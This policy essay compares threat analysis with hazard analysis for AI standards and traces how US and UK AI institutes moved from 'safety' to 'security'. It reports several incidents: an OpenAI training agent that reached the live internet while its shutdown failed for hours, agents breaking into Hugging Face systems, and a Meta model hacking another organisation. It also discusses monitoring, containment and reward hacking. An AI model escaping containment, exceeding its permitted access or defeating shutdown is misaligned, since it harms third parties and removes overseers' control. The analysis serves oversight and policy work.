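The dangers that a standard on advanced AI covers depend partly on how its drafters look for them. Security engineers use threat analysis to look for people who might attack something of value, while safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for conditions that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A delegation focused on security may therefore propose different clauses from one focused on safety, even if neither names a frontier risk.

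### Threat analysis and hazard analysis

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a security problem as having three elements: an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is something worth protecting, such as a model's weights. The adversary is someone who means to steal, damage or exploit it, such as a criminal group or a disloyal employee. The vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can use, such as a badly configured server. If any of the three is missing, there is no threat to analyse.

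Hazard analysis starts with a harm, such as a blackout or a wrong dose of medicine, and works back through the events that might cause it. The cause may be a software bug, a badly specified task or a misaligned objective (a goal that differs from what the developers intended). The analyst estimates how likely and severe each outcome is, then adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

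Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message m, so Alice attaches a checksum, CRC(m), a short number calculated from the contents. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. The checksum is good enough against noise, but an eavesdropper, Eve, can replace the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), which also depends on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob know.

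The two methods also measure success differently. Safety work usually tries to reduce the average harm over the situations a system will meet, while security work tries to reduce the worst harm an adversary can bring about, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain. In simplified form:

average harm = sum of p(x) × L(x) over all inputs x

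worst harm = largest L(x) among the inputs an adversary can choose

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in normal use, and L(x) is the harm it leads to.

If one request in a million makes a chatbot reveal something dangerous, a chatbot that gets ten million requests a day will do so by accident about ten times a day. An attacker who has found the right wording can make it happen every time. A filter that catches 99% of the accidental cases would prevent most of the accidental harm, but if an attacker can get round it by rephrasing the request, the worst case stays as bad as before. Qi and colleagues warn that someone who thinks only about adversaries may neglect such a simple safeguard, while someone who thinks only about accidents may overlook what an attacker could still do.

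A safety framing can also leave out security. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model, "safety" occurs 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. Medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014.

The two papers distinguish safety from security slightly differently. Lin and colleagues use intention, so they count any deliberate attack as a security matter. Qi and colleagues mainly use what needs protection. In their definition, safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a virus, both papers would class the trick as a security failure, but Qi and colleagues would class the resulting deaths as a safety matter.

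American policy in effect avoids this difficulty by treating the nation as the asset, the terrorist as the adversary, and the model as a weapon. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, acknowledges this broader use of "security" but concentrates on the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. Misuse fits threat analysis well in either sense, but loss of control is harder to fit because it is not obvious who the adversary is.

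### The OpenAI pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached the public internet, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

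OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case, the structured argument that the work was acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true, and neither covered the shutdown. The pause ended on 1 October.

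A threat analyst would first have to identify an adversary. No outsider took part, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent was trying to hurt anyone. But the analyst can count the agent itself as the adversary, much as NIST's draft on data center security treats agents as possible insider threats. The assets are then OpenAI's network and other people's computers, and the vulnerability is the gap in the network restrictions.

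A hazard analyst would start with the event to avoid, a model in training acting outside its test environment, and list everything that contributed to it. The list would include the gap, the failed shutdown and the long wait before someone intervened. It might also include the training, if that rewarded the agent for finding an answer by any means.

The table lists example clauses that each method might produce. No standards body has adopted them in this form, though several resemble rules that OpenAI has set for itself.

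| Possible clause | Question from threat analysis | Question from hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate training runs so that the failure of one control does not open the internet | What could the agent reach if it got past one barrier? | What harm could follow if the agent acted outside the test environment? |
| Give an agent only the access its task requires | Which accounts and services could it exploit? | Which permissions could turn a mistake into an accident? |
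| Set a maximum time from alert to shutdown, and test the shutdown regularly | How long would an intruder have? | What happens if the shutdown fails? |
| Report incidents and near misses in a common format | Which weakness should other developers fix? | Which chain of events should they avoid? |
| Have skilled testers attack the barriers before a major run | Can a determined adversary defeat them? | None specific to this method |
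| Before a run continues, give evidence that the agent respects limits it could break | None, if the barriers hold | Why did the agent use the gap, and would it do so again? |
| Check whether training rewards the agent for breaking rules | None | Did the developer cause the behaviour? |

The methods agree on the first four clauses. OpenAI had adopted much of this after an earlier incident in which its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires stronger isolation for code that models write, and controls designed so that a single breach does not give access to the internet. OpenAI also reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges and began automating tests of its barriers.

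Under the August rules, staff were also expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert was false. In September the alert came quickly, but the run apparently continued for about five times as long as this rule allowed. A clause requiring only monitoring would not have helped, but one requiring regular tests of the shutdown might have. By November OpenAI was training its models offline and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor can check that kind of limit by timing a test.

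The methods differ most on when work may resume. A threat analyst would allow it once the gap is closed and testers have failed to find another. A hazard analyst also wants to know why the agent went through the gap, because a model with the same tendencies may find the next one. OpenAI applied both tests. It made ending the pause conditional on a verified repair and further attacks by testers. It also planned a new training run with improvements to alignment instead of resuming training of the model that had got out, a precaution that would have been unnecessary if the network gap were the only concern.

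On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, so they draw on both methods.

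Safety and security methods can support the same clause but differ on its details. Lin and colleagues point out that openness, which helps people correct safety problems, may reveal weaknesses to attackers. After an escape like the one in September, accident investigators elsewhere would want a full account, while security staff would want to withhold the escape method until other companies had closed the same gap. A reporting standard could allow a prompt confidential report and a later public one.

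Legislators have begun to combine safety and security requirements. According to CPO Magazine, an Illinois bill requires developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and have an outside auditor examine their security safeguards every year.

### Arguments for the security framing

One argument for the security framing is that it focuses attention on harms evaluators can test. A threat analysis identifies an actor and an act, which a tester can turn into a task with a clear result. The Commerce Department took this approach in June 2025, when it told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, listed similar serious risks in a letter for the UK government (2025) defending the British institute's new name. He added that the name matched what the public expected of such a body.

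*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that good behaviour in a test does not prove that a model will behave well elsewhere. An agency with a small budget still has good reason to begin with what it can measure, as long as it does not mistake the result for a general assurance of safety.

Security agencies also have knowledge that civilian scientists lack. Ian Hogarth, chair of the British institute, told UKAuthority that the institute had focused on security from the start, and welcomed a "deepening partnership with the national security community". In the United States, the TRAINS task force also brings civilian scientists and security agencies together.

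The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the British partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities threatened national security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also links weaker limits on AI risk to weaker national security. An evaluator can consult weapons scientists without helping the armed forces buy AI models, but a defence ministry that tests models it wants to use has an interest in the result. A standard could address this by requiring testers to be independent of buyers.

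Supporters of the security framing can also give political reasons for it. In a statement to Axios (2025), Kyle presented the British renaming as part of an effort to "supercharge, not suppress" AI. Politicians in the United States had begun to avoid the word "safety" before Trump's return. A bipartisan bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, which a committee approved in 2024, would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. That name also omits "security", so the bill is better evidence that "safety" had become a liability than that "security" was popular.

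The change from "safety" to "security" did not satisfy everyone who wanted a friendlier attitude to AI. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the Center for Data Innovation complains that the British government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk, and proposes an "AI Solutions Institute" to promote the technology's use. The security framing may win political support for tests and stronger barriers, but not necessarily for a delay when a test goes badly. While OpenAI's models were paused, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

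The remaining argument for a security framing is that people drafting AI standards can adapt decades of established cybersecurity practice on access, logging and incident response. Qi and colleagues note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already refers readers to the agency's cybersecurity framework for AI security, but to transport and healthcare for AI safety.

Safety engineering is also mature, so this argument proves less than it seems to. OpenAI took the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, though it calls safety cases for AI "an aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve. Security does have more relevant experience with containment, because the computers that hold an AI agent are much like other computers. Aviation has no comparable experience with alignment, because its engineers have never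 had to assess a system that might be trying to please its evaluators.

### Loss of control and accidents

Critics fear that a focus on security will leave less room for work on dangers that don't come from a human adversary. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that the renamed institutes and changing summit titles show a common shift in public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release, although each change had its own cause. The definitions partly support this worry. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem, so an agency that took their definition of security literally would leave out misalignment.

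In practice, many people define security more broadly. *AI Security Priorities* includes using security techniques "to contain and control potentially malicious AI agents". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the Hugging Face break-in and other cases of misaligned behaviour show the need for stronger "safety and cybersecurity standards". The AI Action Plan supports research on control and interpretability and presents both as matters of national security.

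Politicians have also responded to loss of control as a security issue. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a series of "security incidents" involving AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and reports that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Almost anyone would see an AI system breaking into other people's computers as a security problem, whether or not a person directed it.

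Assuming that any agent may be hostile works for containment but much less well for alignment. It lets engineers limit the damage without knowing what the agent wants, but they have to watch the agent continuously. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An agent may also become good enough at hacking to get past barriers that contained earlier agents. A standard that deals only with barriers would then offer little protection, but also requiring evidence of alignment would still address part of the danger.

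Under a security framing, ordinary accidents are easier to miss than escapes by an AI system. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent edit patient records, and the agent merges the files of two people with the same name. As a result, one patient receives penicillin meant for the other. Nobody attacked the hospital, the agent stayed within its permissions, and the access logs look normal. A hazard analyst would ask what happens when two patients share a name, but a threat analyst has no particular reason to.

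Some accidents involve a security breach and so attract attention from security staff. According to the article on Lieu's website, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company set up the model's internet access incorrectly. Security rules can require correct configuration, but analysts studying hazards also assume that people will sometimes get it wrong, and ask whether a single mistake should be enough to cause harm.

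### Bias and other social harms

The clearest public dispute over social harms was in Britain. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told LBC he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased AI in countries including Australia and the Netherlands, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also argues that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, and that it left the people affected with fewer ways to contest the institute's work.

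In a written statement for the UK government, Kyle answered that little had changed. He said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on", and that his own department dealt with bias and freedom of speech. This is a reasonable defence if another office does that work, since a specialist in nerve agents is not the best person to examine software that screens job applicants. It is a weaker defence of the American change, because the Commerce Department removed individual rights from the center's stated tasks without naming an office to take them over.

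Sources disagree about whether the British remit shrank. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) attributes the new name to "a broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. In his own explanation, which is better evidence, Kyle excludes bias from the remit.

Threat analysis helps explain which social harms stayed in scope. The British institute kept fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which both have an offender and a victim. Discrimination often has no adversary. For example, a bank's model may reject applicants from one district because it learned from old decisions, without an attacker or any intent by the bank's staff. A security framing can therefore include social harms, but it favours those that resemble crimes.

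Companies do not have to follow the government's division between safety and security. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes fairness and transparency in its definition of AI safety and treats the two as complementary parts of one framework. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a broad framework, but its experts could make the same case in a standards committee.

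### Secret tests and public standards

The security framing creates a problem particular to public standards, which have to specify what a laboratory should do and how to judge the result. If the American test for a dangerous model is classified, as the NSA's is under the June 2026 order, a standards committee cannot cite it and a laboratory in Seoul cannot repeat it. Other countries then have to trust the United States or write their own test. Mingyan Liu made a similar criticism of the NSA's role, that nobody outside could catch a mistake, though Liu was concerned more with American oversight than with international standards.

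Qi and colleagues report that American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety methods with other countries than nuclear security methods, because information on security could expose weaknesses at American sites. This is a discouraging precedent for sharing AI work, which the United States has moved under the heading of security.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a standard doesn't have to contain the secret information. For example, anyone can read how to calculate Alice and Bob's authentication code, and only the key is private. A committee could likewise publish how to recruit testers, run a model, score its answers and report uncertainty, while each government kept its own test questions about nerve agents secret. The Canadian member of the evaluators' network recommended much the same in 2026.

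This solves only part of the problem. Bob can check Alice's code because he has the same key, but two laboratories with different secret questions cannot be sure they are measuring the same thing. They could first compare results on a public set of harmless questions, but a model may do well on those and badly on the secret ones, or the reverse.

Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Russian uses *bezopasnost* for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) lists AI safety, AI security, functional safety and cybersecurity among the English terms whose Chinese equivalents share the root *anquan*. On an international committee, a Chinese engineer might therefore reasonably assume that an American proposal on "AI security" covers accidents, when its author meant only attacks.

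Qi and colleagues recommend that negotiators state which objectives they mean. Drafters of a standard can do this in its scope and definitions. To cover an incident like the one in September, they can refer to actions by an AI system that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, which is close to the wording that CAISSI and two security agencies used in October. The way translators render "security" would then not change what the standard covers.

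## Did the change of language cause a change of topics?

Since June 2025 the center has published more on hacking and Chinese models than the AI Safety Institute did, and nothing on discrimination. American diplomats have voted against a UN text on military AI that was much like one they supported in 2024. These changes came after officials in Washington stopped talking about safety, but the timing alone does not show that the new language caused them. During the same period, a new administration took office, AI models became much better at hacking, and the center's directors changed in quick succession.

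There are four plausible explanations, and each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Mandate: the tasks set in June 2025 redirected the work | Topics in the new mandate grow and omitted ones shrink, starting soon after June 2025, and staff cite the mandate as their reason |
| Labels: officials renamed the work but left it alone | The same people continue the same projects under new titles |
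| Events: the behaviour and abilities of new AI models set the agenda | Topics change after a striking release or incident, even in ways the mandate did not mention |
| Capacity: money, staff and leadership decided what got done | The center keeps up the work it can afford and leaves other assigned tasks undone |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The effects of the mandate and the new name are especially hard to separate because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced both in the same statement.

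### The dating test

A project that SC 42 registered before June 2025 cannot have begun because of the renaming, whatever its American contributors now call their work. International standards take years to write, so even one published after the renaming may have begun before it.

The test applies only to how a project began, so it would miss later changes to an old draft. After June 2025, American experts may have changed their comments on such a draft, for example by asking the editor to cut a paragraph on misaligned agents or add one on model theft. A starting date after June 2025 also proves little by itself. Singapore, for example, announced its red-teaming proposal in April 2026 but had its own reasons for making it.

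The choice of cut-off date also matters. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, more than four months before the center was renamed. An expert who saw where policy was heading could have acted in February. Work that began between the two dates might have been influenced by the new administration, but not by the center's new name.

Members of ISO and IEC had proposed at least 14 of the 15 projects on NIST's list before the renaming, and most of them before Trump's return. A proposal first conceived in June 2025 would have had to pass the American committees and then a 12-week ballot, so SC 42 could hardly have accepted it before the autumn. The renaming therefore does not explain the list. The dates do not show whether the renaming changed what Americans have said about those drafts since then.

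Domestic testing can change much faster, because a team can put together an evaluation from existing benchmarks in weeks. Even so, much of the center's work is older than its name. The institute set up the TRAINS task force in 2024 and described its experiments on hijacked agents in January 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that a federal technology loan now providing about a third of the center's budget also predates the renaming, and that the loan's purpose already included testing models for "dual-use capabilities". The evaluations of Chinese models are newer. The first major one appeared in September 2025, almost four months after the renaming and two months after the AI Action Plan asked for such work.

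Diplomacy can change fastest of all, because the State Department can send a delegation new instructions overnight. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, almost four months before the renaming. In August, two months after the renaming, American diplomats allowed the UN's scientific panel to be approved without a vote, and they began voting against UN texts on AI only in the autumn. None of these dates is evidence that the renaming caused the change. The later proposal to write "super intelligence" into an ITU resolution does follow from an order about language. But the proposal's request to end the ITU's work on AI governance continued a policy the White House had announced to the UN a year earlier.

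### Continuation or change of priorities?

Commentators disagreed about the renaming from the start. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it continued the institute's core mission "under a new name", in a statement that MacKenzie quotes. A month later, Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, called it "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He saw a move away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". A NIST (2025) slide from that June was titled "Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute", which is closer to Carvao's reading.

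Both were judging an announcement, because the center had done little under its new name. Carson also had a reason to stress continuity, having used the same statement to ask lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority. Congress is more likely to fund an established mission with bipartisan support than a new one.

The center's testing since then mostly supports Carson. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported, based on two sources, that the center was continuing its model testing and research as before. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still its "head of AI safety", although officials had avoided the word "safety" for a year.

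The center's internal structure also looks familiar. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams:

- Agent Security
- Applied Systems
- Chem/Bio
- Cyber
- Frontier Assessment
- Partnerships

The institute's tests already covered biology, cyberattacks and general capabilities in 2024. The Agent Security team continues the work on hijacking and also assesses "reward hacking", or cheating to earn a high score. Reward hacking worries researchers who study loss of control, and it is therefore listed here as a security risk.

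Carvao's point about public accountability has more support now than it did in 2025. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May 2026 without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. NIST still issues guidance, such as the November draft on uplift, so the restriction seems to apply to findings about particular models. But these decisions came about a year after the renaming, and Lutnick's statement did not require them.

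Carvao was less accurate about speed. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which a government that put speed above everything else would not have done.

The mandate explains some changes of topic well. Lutnick asked for tests of adversaries' AI systems, the Action Plan repeated the request, and the center then ran such tests, citing the plan. The center also stopped listing individual rights and synthetic content among its concerns after Lutnick left them out of its tasks. The guidance on control incidents is evidence against this explanation, because Lutnick had mentioned AI systems that act against their operators only when an adversary had built them.

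The lack of published tests for loss of control is weaker evidence of a change of topics than it seems. In his memorandum, Biden had instructed the institute to test for autonomous malicious behaviour, but no published results of such tests are known. The new mandate removed that instruction, but may not have ended any testing.

Britain's institute kept its research on loss of control after adopting the word "security", which suggests that the word alone does not change an agency's topics. The comparison is rough because the British institute had no orders to secure national dominance in standards and has far more money than its American counterpart. The difference between the two agencies therefore probably comes from their mandates, their budgets, or both.

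### Claude Mythos Preview and later events

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company first gave it only to a small group of organisations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the group reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. IFP describes a hurried response in Washington. The White House formed a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

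American policy turned towards hacking soon after April, with Trump's order of 2 June, which is what we would expect if events set the agenda. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this a "notable turn" from the administration's general approach, and points out that the order does not mention priorities from six months earlier, such as overriding state AI laws and keeping "woke" AI out of federal agencies. An administration following only its 2025 programme would probably have included them.

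The institute was already testing for hacking in 2024, so Mythos cannot explain why the center does so. Mythos did not prompt the White House to ask for more money either. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes an extra $16 million for the center, partly for rapid tests of frontier systems, but according to IFP, officials prepared it before the model's release. Mythos better explains why the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the president's staff took up a subject that a small office at NIST had been studying for two years.

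More powerful officials then largely bypassed the center. According to Transformer, the export controls on Mythos and Fable came out of a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The center's director was briefed on the technical details, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little influence. Events can therefore make a topic more important in Washington without strengthening the office that would take it to a standards committee.

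Events may also have led officials to take up loss of control again. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News. He has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. The center and two security agencies published their advice on control incidents in October. This timing is consistent with the incidents prompting the advice, but the center had asked the public about agents with unintended aims in January, before Mythos and the summer's break-ins. Its staff were evidently already concerned, and the incidents may have helped them get the advice published.

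It is too early to look for an effect in SC 42, because an American proposal prompted by Mythos would have needed months to get through INCITS and the ballot. In diplomacy, the talks with China on AI incidents fit the explanation that events changed the topics, since they began in September after a summer of incidents. The American position in the UN does not fit it, because the United States voted against a text on AI in November 2026 much as it had a year earlier.

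### Money, staff and directors

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The technology loan adds another $10 million over two years, so the center has about $15 million to spend this year. Press comparisons with the British institute's budget differ because of this loan. ABC News puts the center's allocation at an eighth of the British budget, apparently without the loan, while Transformer includes the loan and puts the British budget at almost six times the center's.

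| Amount per year | What it would pay for or who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, with half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | House bill, for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited center |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the center's Action Plan tasks related to "AI readiness" |
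| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn |

Congress's decision for 2027 is unclear. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the center.

NIST does not seem to publish the number of people who work there. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing power or contractors. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring.

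The center's leadership has also been unstable. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, who served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, a Commerce spokesperson said Fall would advance "the technical standards that protect our national and economic security".

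Fall resigned in July after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been interim, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by early November. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also run the center since July. This may help standards work, because Raman oversees the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which brings federal views to SC 42.

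Limited capacity explains the center's near absence from international committees quite well. The Partnerships team is the only one whose listed activities include work with standards bodies, and it must also write guidelines and manage the agreements with developers. IFP estimates that fully sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost $10.2 million a year, slightly more than Congress gave the center for all its work. Even with $26 million, the center could spare only a small team for standards bodies.

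The same estimates may help explain the lack of work on controlling AI systems. IFP thinks a center with $26 million would be too small to take part in the Pentagon-led research programme that the Action Plan recommended, and the actual center has little more than half that amount. Officials assigned the work but did not fund it, so the lack of results does not show that they had lost interest in the subject.

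A lack of money does not explain other changes. Publishing a report that staff have already written costs almost nothing, and voting for a resolution costs no more than voting against it. ITL chose general subjects for its zero drafts even though its budget is more than twice IFP's $84 million estimate. Capacity also depends partly on policy, since the White House removed Burns.

### The House bill

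The center still exists only by decision of the Commerce Secretary. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, putting "security" in its name for the first time.

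Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer explains that House rules prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. Roll Call reports that Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount and promised to work on it later.

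The bill would also commission a study on moving the center out of NIST, to another part of Commerce or to a separate agency within it. Such a move could affect standards work more than another name change would, because the center would no longer be in the same agency as ITL. Some members have considered the Energy, Defense or State Departments instead, partly because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for danger.

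The full House is not known to have voted on the bill. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was still debating AI regulation in mid-September and that nobody expected a vote soon. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Obernolte would have to start again.

If the bill passed, the mandate explanation would be easier to test, because tasks written into law would stay the same when officials changed their language. Any later change in the center's work would then need another cause.

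### Company experts and loss of control

All four explanations assume that something changed, which may not be true in SC 42. Neither NIST nor the companies that dominate the American committee are known to have pushed the topic of loss of control there, even when the US government talked freely about safety. If they never did, the change of language could not have made them stop.

The companies had ordinary commercial reasons not to seek a standard on whether a model would resist a shutdown. A company sends an engineer to SC 42 for years because it wants standards that its customers will ask for and its products can meet. A bank that buys a chatbot may want proof that the supplier manages its data properly, but it is unlikely to ask about shutdown resistance. Only a few companies build models for which it is a serious question, and they can discuss it with the center under their confidential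 agreements. They may prefer this to a public standard that a foreign regulator could make compulsory.

The companies' interests have probably changed less than the US government's language. The companies still sell in Europe, where the AI Act gives them a reason to follow standards and officials accept the word "safety". Lutnick's instruction to seek American dominance does not change what European customers want from a supplier. The make-up of the delegation therefore explains the missing topic better than any of the four.

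This explanation also has a weakness, because it rests on the absence of known proposals in a committee that keeps most of its papers private. American experts might have raised loss of control in comments on other countries' drafts, such as those on controllability and human oversight, and stopped in 2025. A later increase in American proposals would be more informative. If American companies began to propose standards on containing AI agents in 2027, the incidents of 2026 would be a likely reason, since the government would have used the language of security for two years without prompting such proposals.

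### Records that would separate the explanations

The most useful record for SC 42 would be American comments on a single draft from both before and after June 2025. Since the subject and many of the people would be the same, a reader could see whether the Americans had stopped asking for text on systems that evade control or had only replaced "safety" with "security". The project on human oversight, which SC 42 agreed to ballot in 2023, may have gone on long enough for this comparison. The minutes of INCITS/Artificial Intelligence would show who had asked for a change. A citation of the Action Plan by NIST's delegate would support the mandate explanation, while a company's complaint about costs would point to commercial interests.

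A list of the center's more than 40 evaluations by date and type of risk would show whether the mix changed in June 2025, after Mythos in April 2026, or not at all. The list would need to include the confidential tests, at least as totals. Staff hours for each risk would help show whether any change was due to capacity or mandate. If managers planned tests for loss of control and cancelled them when people left, the reason was capacity. If they removed the tests from the plan within weeks of Lutnick's statement, while the staff were still there, the reason was more likely the mandate. The file on AI 800-1, the misuse guideline that the center apparently never finished, might answer the same question for a risk that Lutnick had told the center to work on.

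In diplomacy, the State Department's instructions to its delegations would largely settle whether the United States objected to the topic or to the forum. Instructions to remove references to human control would show an objection to the topic, while instructions to oppose any UN text on AI would show an objection to the forum.

Outsiders can request some of these papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers NIST and the State Department. Both can withhold classified material and companies' confidential information. The act does not cover INCITS or ANSI because they are private, so the records of the body that decides American positions in SC 42 are harder to get than those of the renamed agency.
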